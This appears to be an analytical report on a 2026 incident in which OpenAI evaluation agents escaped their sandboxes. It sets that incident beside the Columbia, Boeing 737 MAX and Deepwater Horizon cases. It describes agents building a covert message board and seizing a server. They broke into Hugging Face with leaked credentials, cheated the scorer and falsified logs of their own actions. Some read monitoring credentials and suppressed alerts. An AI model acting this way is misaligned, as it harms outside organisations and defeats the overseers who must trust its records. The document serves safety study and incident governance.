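On May 8 OpenAI gave an agent in training a spreadsheet task that was unintentionally impossible, because it depended on internet files the agent could not reach. The agent tried to get online through the server and failed, but left a file behind. On May 12 another agent needed a protein database it could not open, and wrote a note on the server: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day other agents began finding notes like this and adding their own, using the server as a message board.

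Nobody at OpenAI appears to have noticed these first notes at the time. Investigators reconstructed them later, much as NASA found two overlooked losses of bipod foam when the Columbia board told it to review its film again.

By May 26 agents had used the server to reach the internet, partly by using information from the board. Around then an internal team saw an agent using the board and saw some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI did not explain in its report what the team did next or whom it told. In June agents were still exchanging messages and reaching outside addresses.

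### What staff saw and what they decided

The table leaves out everything that OpenAI discovered only in its later investigation.

| Date in 2026 | What people saw | Who saw it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Months before the attack | Too little monitoring of new models during tests | Two employees, who emailed executives | Executives said the tests had to go ahead quickly |
| Around May 26 | Use of the message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | None that OpenAI has described |
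| June 27 | Agents scanning the research network and passing messages through the server | Incident responders | On-call staff advised that the evaluation need not stop |
| July 5 | Agents with administrator control of the server | Incident responders | Rebuild the server; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the server | Security staff | Stop the evaluation |

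DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a September 2026 New York Times story, made the emails public. The two employees worried that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures. An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for reporting them.

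The June 27 alert came from a security tool that had detected agents scanning the network for openings. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym, an evaluation in which an agent must turn a given weakness in a program into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work to measure the most its models could do. The best defence of the advice to let the run continue is that an agent scanning a network during a hacking test can easily look like it is doing its job.

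But besides the scan, the responders knew that agents were using the server as an improvised message board and to reach other parts of the network, neither of which was part of the task. Agents had also gained administrator control of the server the day before, but responders do not appear to have discovered this until July 5.

They discovered it then because the server had stopped working after the agents overloaded it. This time OpenAI did much more. It took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials, blocked the routes they had used and told the software's maker about the flaw. Two days later it restarted its cyber evaluations. Its responders had identified a message board eight days earlier, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not yet know about the message board or see why communication between agents mattered.

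### From the restart to the break-in

Agents reached the internet again early on July 8, less than two days after the rebuilt server came online. They set up new message boards the same day. On July 10 an agent found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed by mistake, and shared them with the others. Between July 11 and 13 agents broke into Hugging Face, ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of code.

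On July 16, Hugging Face announced an intrusion. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. It connected the intrusion to its own agents only after the alert on July 19, which concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's systems. On July 20, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials.

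OpenAI therefore learned of its part seven days after the break-in ended, through an alarm about something else. Hugging Face had already found the name of OpenAI's server in its evidence, so it would probably have traced the attack to OpenAI eventually.

### How the agents behaved

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, but only a small minority found the main message board. Wijk and colleagues counted about 1,200 agents that used it and more than 70,000 messages and files on it. About 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and did not plan to release. Most of the others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could use with more safeguards.

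To pass an ExploitGym task, an agent has to retrieve a secret string of characters by exploiting a specified weakness. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the string without exploiting the weakness. They believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, although OpenAI had not set up that check. They therefore wanted to learn how the scorer worked, and some hoped to find clues at Hugging Face.

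The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as outside their task but joined because they expected the results to help the group and tended to help other agents. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined. In hindsight, the board looks like what OpenAI most needed to watch, but nobody had those figures in June, and the earlier notes on the server had mostly been requests for missing files and exchanges of technical information.

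The investigators also found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they studied had shown interest in altering those records. About 7% of the records contained false entries, all of which appeared to the investigators to be small tests. The agents' stated aim was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. An investigator still has to treat such records with more care than Boeing's emails, because agents can alter the records of their own actions.

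### What training had rewarded

When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that it had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and was rewarded. In another, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but its tools had no way to set one. It took control of the machine it was running on, changed the time and was also rewarded.

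OpenAI measured how often this happened during one of the training runs behind the research model. As training went on, agents tried more often to probe systems they should not have touched. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed about the same, but more serious cases, such as sharing data they were not supposed to share, rose sharply. A rising rate is better evidence of a problem than one strange note, but OpenAI calculated these rates only after the attack.

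The server may also have helped cause the behaviour. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could use the message board and reach the internet through the server. If the company had closed both in May, the agents it tested in July might have been less practised at using them. This differs from the Columbia case, where foam loss on one shuttle flight did not make the next tank shed more foam.

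Impossible tasks made the cheating worse. In OpenAI's tests, no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (about 22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. OpenAI could have checked for unsolved tasks without knowing anything about Hugging Face, but it would have had to guess that they would drive agents to cheat on this scale.

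### Whether monitoring would have stopped it

OpenAI concluded that the chain-of-thought monitoring it had in place by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It had this kind of monitoring in July but used it mainly on coding agents that its staff worked with, not on research runs.

After the June 27 alert, OpenAI had two weeks to stop the evaluation. A day would have been enough, but nobody decided to stop it. A change in OpenAI's rules may therefore matter more than the extra monitoring. OpenAI now expects teams that receive a serious alert to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June the run continued because nobody had shown that it needed to stop, just as NASA's engineers had to show a "mandatory need" before anyone would photograph Columbia.

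OpenAI did not say how many false alarms the new monitoring produces, and a monitor that flagged every run would also have caught this one. Agents may also interfere with the monitoring. In October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch monitoring off, according to the Associated Press article *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

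### How much of this is hindsight?

OpenAI accepted that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Sabin (2026) went further in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, writing that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, overstated OpenAI's position, because OpenAI had not claimed that the breach could have been prevented. OpenAI responded on July 5, and the agents were back on the internet within three days.

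California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth and speed before safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. No court has yet tested this claim. Bonta made it after the attack, and Fischhoff's students also found outcomes more predictable after reading them.

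OpenAI's staff could have seen at the time that the isolation had failed. Responders knew on June 27 that agents were communicating through a server meant for installing software, and on July 5 that agents had taken the server over. Blaming staff for not expecting an attack on Hugging Face in particular would rely on hindsight. Agents doing other work had used exposed Hugging Face credentials on May 13 and 26, but OpenAI seems to have learned this only later, and it found no evidence of a link to the July attack.

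The July 5 discovery is the strongest warning by the three tests. Staff recorded it at the time, and it reached people who could have kept the evaluations closed. Nobody has published how often agents seize control of a company's servers in evaluations that end harmlessly, but it is probably rare. The June 27 alert also passes the first two tests but is weaker on the third, because scans are normal in a hacking evaluation. The message board should have counted for more, though.

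The other two signals are harder to judge. The team that saw the board in May may have written down what it saw and told someone with authority, but OpenAI has not said so. The employees' emails reached executives and described a missing safeguard, which makes them more useful than a general complaint. However, security staff at many companies ask for more monitoring than they get, and usually no such attack follows.

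### The comparison with foam

NASA's specification allowed no foam to hit the orbiter, and OpenAI's sandboxes were supposed to keep agents isolated from each other. Staff at both organizations saw these requirements broken and carried on. They also repaired the damage more thoroughly than they addressed its cause. After the first known loss of bipod foam, NASA fixed the tiles and closed the matter. OpenAI rebuilt its server and blocked the routes that agents had used, but then ran cyber evaluations again with agents that had learned to look for such routes.

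The decision on June 27 most resembles NASA's decision to downgrade the foam strike of October 2002 and keep flying. OpenAI's on-call staff also treated a surprising event as something that could wait. They had less time and probably less authority than NASA's managers, who discussed the foam in formal reviews.

The comparison with Columbia is weaker on timing. NASA had known about falling foam for more than 21 years before Columbia's last launch, while OpenAI had about six and a half weeks between the team's first observation and the break-in. Normalization of deviance requires people to get used to a problem, but OpenAI's staff had few occasions to do so, and different people seem to have dealt with each one. Unfamiliarity and poor communication explain their decisions at least as well as habit does.

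Nobody died in the Hugging Face break-in either. Hugging Face lost control of some servers, credentials and private code, but it could replace the credentials and rebuild the servers. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data. A manager who weighed the risk on July 5 could reasonably have expected a smaller loss than a NASA manager deciding whether to launch seven people could.

In one respect OpenAI had more reason to stop than NASA did. Its agents could respond to a repair by looking for another way out, which the foam on the shuttle's bipod ramp could not do. The agents did find another way, through a flaw that nobody had known about. Once OpenAI knew that its agents would search for a way out, closing one route was only weak evidence that the next run would be safe.

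### Whether the signals were specific to OpenAI

Anthropic, Google and Meta have also disclosed that their models escaped from tests and attacked other computer systems without the companies' knowledge, DT Next reported. Two of Anthropic's Claude models and an internal model breached three organisations in incidents dating back to April 2026, before the first note appeared on OpenAI's message board. One of the models published a harmful software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September.

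Wijk and colleagues noted that other companies' agents had also improvised message boards. They also cited METR's *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, which found that on hard tasks agents often broke the limits set for them and acted deceptively. The report was a public warning, seven weeks before the attack, of the behaviour that impossible tasks later produced in OpenAI's agents. OpenAI could not have learned from it which evaluation would go wrong.

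OpenAI's spokesman used this argument in the company's defence, saying the California lawsuit singled it out over a challenge that every major AI developer had identified. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that the problem was "in some sense" specific to OpenAI, because its security had been very bad and its training careless, but that other companies were not much better. David Robinson, who had worked on safety transparency at OpenAI for more than three years, also criticised "OpenAI and other labs" after he left, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*.

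OpenAI has the largest known number of incidents, but reported totals differ. The New York Times described about a dozen, while Bonta referred to 80. Neither count measures how often OpenAI's agents misbehave, because that also depends on how many agents it runs. To use invented numbers, if one developer found 80 incidents in four billion runs and another found five in 100 million, the second developer's rate would be two and a half times the first's. Counts also rise when a company searches its records, as OpenAI did after July.

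The evidence therefore suggests that developers share this problem and that OpenAI handled it badly. If agents at every leading company sometimes escape from tests, an escape is weak evidence of which company is careless, though it is still a good reason to stop the test. How staff respond to the first escape is better evidence. Readers can judge OpenAI's response because the company published its timeline, but Anthropic, Google and Meta have not published one in comparable detail.

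## Engineering signals that AI development lacks

OpenAI could have kept its timeline private. Boeing, NASA and BP had less control over much of the evidence about them, because design requirements and inspection schedules had created it and investigators could obtain it. AI developers have no equivalent for much of this evidence. Some of it depends on physical parts or exact specifications, which a trained model does not have. Other evidence is missing only because no law or public body requires anyone to produce it.

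### Requirements and departures from them

Engineers can count violations of an exact requirement without first arguing about how much each one matters. NASA's requirements prohibited foam from striking the orbiter, so every strike was a violation. A developer can set exact requirements for the computers around a model, for example that agents in separate sandboxes must not exchange messages. The model's behaviour is much harder to specify, because it varies with situations that nobody has listed, and somebody has to judge what counts as misbehaviour.

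Wijk and colleagues ran into this difficulty when they counted how many of OpenAI's agents had shown interest in tampering with the records of their actions. A strict definition gave at least 20%. Earlier estimates, which used looser criteria that included some other ways of cheating the scorer, gave about 50%. If OpenAI had set a limit of 30%, whether its agents exceeded it would have depended on the definition.

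The agents' instructions did contain one exact rule, to attack each program only through the weakness specified. But the test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be attacked that way. An agent given one of those could only fail or cheat, so a count of cheating would partly measure a fault in the test.

### An inspection years overdue

Besides the survey of its workers, Transocean commissioned a 112-page assessment of Deepwater Horizon's equipment in 2010. According to Urbina, it found that many key components, including the blowout preventer's rams and failsafe valves, had not been fully inspected since 2000, although guidelines called for an inspection every three to five years. One worker complained in the survey that the nine-year-old rig had never been in dry dock and that "we can only work around so much".

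An overdue inspection is an unusually clear signal, because anyone who knows the date of the last inspection can spot it. But it does not show that a part is worn, and even a perfectly maintained shear ram could have failed to seal the well because the buckled pipe was out of its reach. A full inspection would have had a better chance of finding the miswiring and failed batteries in the preventer's controls. Nobody seems to have published how many other rigs were equally late, so it is hard to say how unusual Deepwater Horizon's delay was.

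The evidence about a model can go out of date, even though the model itself does not wear out like a valve. Its developer may connect it to new tools after testing it, or attackers may find new ways to misuse it. Nothing about AI prevents a developer from setting a date for repeating each evaluation, which would let outsiders see when one was late.

### The FAA's calculation after the Lion Air crash

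When hundreds of nearly identical aircraft fly every day, engineers can estimate how often a fault will kill people. The FAA does this with its Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology. The National Academies' *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022) explains that the agency uses the results to decide whether an aircraft is unsafe and what to do about it. FAA staff applied the method to MCAS on December 3, 2018, five weeks after Lion Air flight 610 crashed. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure obtained the analysis, including its assumptions.

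| Input | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Eventual size of the fleet | 4,800 aircraft |
| Lifetime of the fleet | 30 years |
| Pilots who would fail to react properly | 1 in 100 |
| Deaths in each crash | Everyone on board, plus 5 people on the ground for every 100 on board |

With MCAS unchanged, the result was more than 15 further crashes and over 2,900 deaths, or about one crash every two years.

The figures also imply how often MCAS would fail. If one failure in 100 ends in a crash, 15 crashes mean about 1,500 failures. A fleet of 4,800 aircraft flies 144,000 aircraft-years in 30 years, so MCAS would wrongly push the nose down about once every 96 aircraft-years. On these assumptions, the roughly 350 aircraft flying in early 2019 would together have a false activation every three or four months, and only the pilots could then prevent a crash.

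That part of the estimate fits what happened. If deliveries were steady, the fleet had accumulated very roughly 285 aircraft-years by the Ethiopian crash, which at the estimated rate would mean about three false activations. MCAS did activate falsely on three flights, two of them with the same bad sensor.

The assumption about pilots was much weaker. By December 2018, two crews had faced the fault in service. One had crashed, and the other had landed after an off-duty pilot worked out what was happening. Neither crew had known about MCAS, so the FAA could reasonably hope that a warning would improve the odds, but it had little evidence that they would reach 99 in 100.

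The FAA had issued that warning in an emergency directive on November 7, telling pilots to use the procedure for a runaway stabilizer. A draft had mentioned MCAS, but the agency removed the name. Its head, Stephen Dickson, later explained that an unfamiliar name might have confused crews in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines on November 10, after many of them had asked for more information.

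An FAA review board considered the calculation on December 11, and the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing redesigned MCAS. Boeing delivered nearly 150 more 737 MAXs between the two crashes, which brought the fleet to 387. The prediction of 15 crashes overstates the risk the FAA accepted, because it assumed 30 years without a repair and the agency expected one within months. But the calculated risk was more than twice the agency's own guideline, according to American Machinist's *US Investigator Raps Boeing and FAA for 737 MAX Certification*.

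The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's steps after the crashes were in line with its process for assessing risk, HSToday reported. The National Academies' experts made 13 recommendations for improving that process, although the FAA declined to discuss the December 2018 analysis with them, according to The Columbian. The FAA also refused to tell the House committee who had known about the analysis. Ali Bahrami, its senior safety official, said he was not familiar with the details.

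The calculation meets the first test for a warning sign, and it meets the second because it reached a review board. It was valuable because its inputs were separate, so a sceptical manager could have questioned them one at a time.

### Why copies of a model do not make a fleet

Copies of an AI model are exactly alike, unlike Boeing's aircraft, and a developer can run thousands of them in a day to count how often they misbehave on a given task. But that rate applies to only one version of the model, and developers replace their models every few months. Tasks also differ from each other far more than flights do.

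The FAA's method also treats failures on different aircraft as separate events, since a bad sensor on one aircraft does not damage the sensor on another. OpenAI's agents, however, influenced each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one agent in 1,000 joins an attack on average. If agents act independently, a typical evaluation with 1,000 agents has one attacker, but if they act together, 999 evaluations may have none and the next may have 1,000. The average rate is the same in both cases, but in the second, someone could watch a few hundred evaluations without seeing any sign of the danger.

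The last step of the calculation is missing for AI, because nobody knows what share of escapes by AI agents would cause serious harm. FAA staff could assume that a crash would kill everyone on board. Better records of AI incidents might help. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of these incidents as nascent, whereas forecasters in aviation and shipping can already use past incidents to predict future ones because someone collects the reports.

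### Six days at OpenAI

In aviation, airlines fly the aircraft, regulators such as the FAA supervise the airlines, and investigators such as the National Transportation Safety Board find out what went wrong. *Beyond Training* (2026) argues that unless separate bodies do these jobs, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicise them.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt had no legal powers to investigate the Hugging Face attack. They worked at OpenAI's offices by agreement, at first for two days. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for a total of six days, and increased the number of agent records they could read from about 285 to about 1,300. OpenAI chose the period they investigated and added one of their seven questions. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

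OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' report, but not a general account of the terms. The investigators wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted. They stood by their findings, but acknowledged that some of their drafting decisions were affected by knowing the report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Investigators who can compel a company to cooperate have less reason to worry about whether they will be invited.

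Shortly before the work began, METR had set out what a full investigation would need, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wanted independent researchers to lead inquiries into the worst incidents, or at least review them in depth, and to trace misbehaviour back to its origins in training. Such an inquiry could take weeks or months.

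| What METR said investigators need | What they had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| To run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| Complete records of what agents did | Slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations in some depth with nine researchers |
| To search training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
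| To remove parts of the training data and see what changes | Outside the agreed scope |

The investigators therefore established much about what the agents did, but little about why training had produced agents that behaved that way. Nobody independent has confirmed OpenAI's account of what its training had rewarded.

The older investigations had gaps too, but the joint federal inquiry into the oil spill had the legal powers that the national commission lacked.

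State governments have some of these powers over OpenAI. Constantin reported that Alabama sent its subpoena weeks after 15 states had told the company to preserve its documents. In September Senator Josh Hawley demanded answers to 16 questions and complained that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). Prosecutors and politicians can obtain documents that METR could not, but they are usually looking for someone to blame. A company that expects a lawsuit has good reason to write down as little as possible. For this reason, *Beyond Training* supports a proposal to separate incident reporting from legal liability.

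A bill from Senator Edward Markey would create a five-member board to investigate incidents, as in aviation, with subpoena powers but no regulatory role. The board would have to publish its findings and would run a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. AI companies currently manage most investigations of their own breaches, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

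### Better records, and agents that falsify them

In one respect, an AI incident should be easier to investigate than a blowout. Jason Anderson died on Deepwater Horizon, so investigators could not ask him why he believed in the bladder effect. Wijk and colleagues could read what the agents wrote to themselves before each decision. Investigators also can't drill Macondo again with 21 centralizers, but a developer can put a model back in the same situation 1,000 times and change one detail, such as whether the task is possible.

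Investigators need access to the model to rerun its behaviour. After the attack, OpenAI (2026) "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the research model, and even its own researchers could not use it. That was a sensible way to contain a model that had just attacked another company. OpenAI said it had encrypted the model rather than deleted it, so a future investigator might still be able to test it in isolation, but no public body has a clear duty to request such a test.

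The records need checking, since about 7% of them contained false entries. Some agents had found a way to make the record show a different action from the one they had taken, and they shared the method with other agents. They left traces when they set it up, and the investigators found no agent that had erased records of its past actions, but accepted that they might have missed a sufficiently skilful forgery. Later in July the agents went further into OpenAI's systems. Constantin reported that they read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the June alert.

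The volume of the records is also a problem. If each of the 1,300 records held two million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need almost 90 years to read them all. The investigators had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the attacking agents. The model once missed a large part of the data and another time invented differences between two sets of records. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception but weren't confident they would have detected it.

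They could still compare records from different systems. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the agent actions that had written them. The results suggested that they had records of the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face used its own evidence to reconstruct about 17,600 actions over two and a half days. To hide what it had done, an agent would have to falsify all of these records consistently. Investigators of AI incidents will probably need at least one record that the agents could not reach, much as a flight recorder is useful partly because a crew cannot rewrite it.

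### Incidents that fall outside the rules

A public register of incidents would show which problems recur, but current rules would leave large gaps in it. Constantin pointed out that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents with their most capable models only once they have placed those models on the market. OpenAI never released the research model that did most of the work at Hugging Face, so the duty to report may not have covered it. A regulator could try to argue that the duty covered GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on the market.

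This is a serious gap because a developer usually has its most capable model before the public does, and may test it with fewer safeguards. In aviation, investigators also examine accidents involving products that are not yet on sale. When the experimental spaceplane SpaceShipTwo broke up on a test flight in 2014, killing one of its pilots, the National Transportation Safety Board investigated and published its findings.

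The EU has separate duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk because of their use. These systems must be able to log events automatically, and their providers must report serious incidents, according to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026). Providers must also investigate these incidents, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) found no specific requirement to report the results. If a provider keeps its findings private, its competitors can't check whether their own systems have the same fault.

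OpenAI has asked the US Congress to require incident reporting, independent assessment and evaluations that a model must pass before release, according to *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026). The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, contains several of these ideas. Lori Trahan, one of its two main sponsors, said that "we can't run AI safety on the honor system", as CFO Dive reported. The other, Jay Obernolte, hoped in September for a hearing in November, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

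A bill described in WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) would have the government license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend work that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would be weaker than certification, because the FAA must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers, whereas the commerce secretary would have to find a danger before stopping a model.

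Certification created a record of Boeing's safety reasoning about the 737 MAX, although it did not prevent the crashes. Boeing had to rate the danger of an MCAS failure and justify that rating with an assumption about how pilots would react. Investigators could later compare that assumption with Boeing's simulator results. AI developers publish system cards, but no authority can require them to write down the assumption on which a release depends.

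### Is the comparison too alarming?

The survey *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reports that researchers who draw on aviation and nuclear power tend to be optimistic that proven forms of safety regulation can work for AI. *Beyond Training* says any earlier industry will offer only partial lessons. Critics can object to the comparison with Boeing, NASA and BP for opposite reasons.

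Developers can correct software quickly, which may make the comparison with these failures less alarming, but MCAS was also software, and its fix came too late to prevent a second crash. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o three days after finishing its release, whereas engineers could not have brought Columbia back from orbit to replace a wing panel. Boeing also expected to fix MCAS quickly. On November 27, 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines' pilots that a fix would take "maybe six weeks-ish". Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed 15 weeks later, and the FAA did not let the MAX return to service until November 2020.

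Certification and pilot training caused some of that delay, whereas a developer can switch off a model on its own computers in minutes once it knows that something is wrong. But OpenAI learned about its agents' attack a week after the break-in ended, and switching them off could not undo the copying of private code. The speed of software is a real advantage when a developer has noticed a fault in a model it still controls, but it helps much less with a model that anyone can download.

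A second objection is that AI has caused no comparable loss. The three older failures killed 364 people, while the Hugging Face attack killed nobody. This is good evidence that AI agents rarely cause disasters, but it is weaker evidence about the future than it seems. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, a standard statistical rule puts its highest plausible chance per trial at about 3/n. A billion harmless agent runs would therefore not rule out three disasters in the next billion, even if the agents stayed the same, and developers keep making them more capable.

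The objector can fairly answer that the same calculation applies to any new technology and does not make a disaster likely. Stopping every AI project as if it were an airliner would also mostly hold back projects that would have done no harm. That is a good reason to match precautions to what a model can do, but not to ignore an alarm about an agent that has already left its sandbox.

### Is it too reassuring?

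Other critics think the older cases make AI look safer than it is, because an AI system can respond to being tested, while foam and cement cannot. According to The Decoder, METR's *Frontier Risk Report* documented 44 incidents at several developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, and some tried to hide what they had done. If a model can behave well because it recognises a test, passing that test is weaker evidence that the model is safe.

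Suppose, using invented numbers, that one model in ten is dangerous and that 95% of safe models pass an evaluation. If only 10% of dangerous models pass, a pass lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10% to about 1%. If dangerous models can cheat and 80% of them pass, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9%. A manager who assumed the first case when the second was true would underestimate the chance of danger by a factor of more than seven.

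Engineers have seen machines behave differently under test before. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and pollute less during them, which researchers exposed by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads. AI developers can likewise monitor models in normal use and compare the results with evaluations. The parallel is imperfect, because Volkswagen's engineers designed the cheating and the cars could not interfere with the researchers' instruments. OpenAI's agents found their own ways to cheat and gained access to some of the systems that recorded and monitored them.

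Defenders of the comparison also argue that many of the signals at Boeing, NASA and BP came from people, and that a model's cheating does not change whether a manager rejected a request for more monitoring. OpenAI's staff also had technical warnings that did not depend on trusting the agents, from a security tool in June and a broken server in July.

But those agents were mainly trying to deceive an automated scorer and made less effort to hide from people. An agent hiding from staff would have had good reason not to overload the server, so the July warning might never have come. It is somewhat reassuring that no published case shows an AI agent hiding from its developer for long while doing serious damage, but developers can't publish cases they failed to detect.
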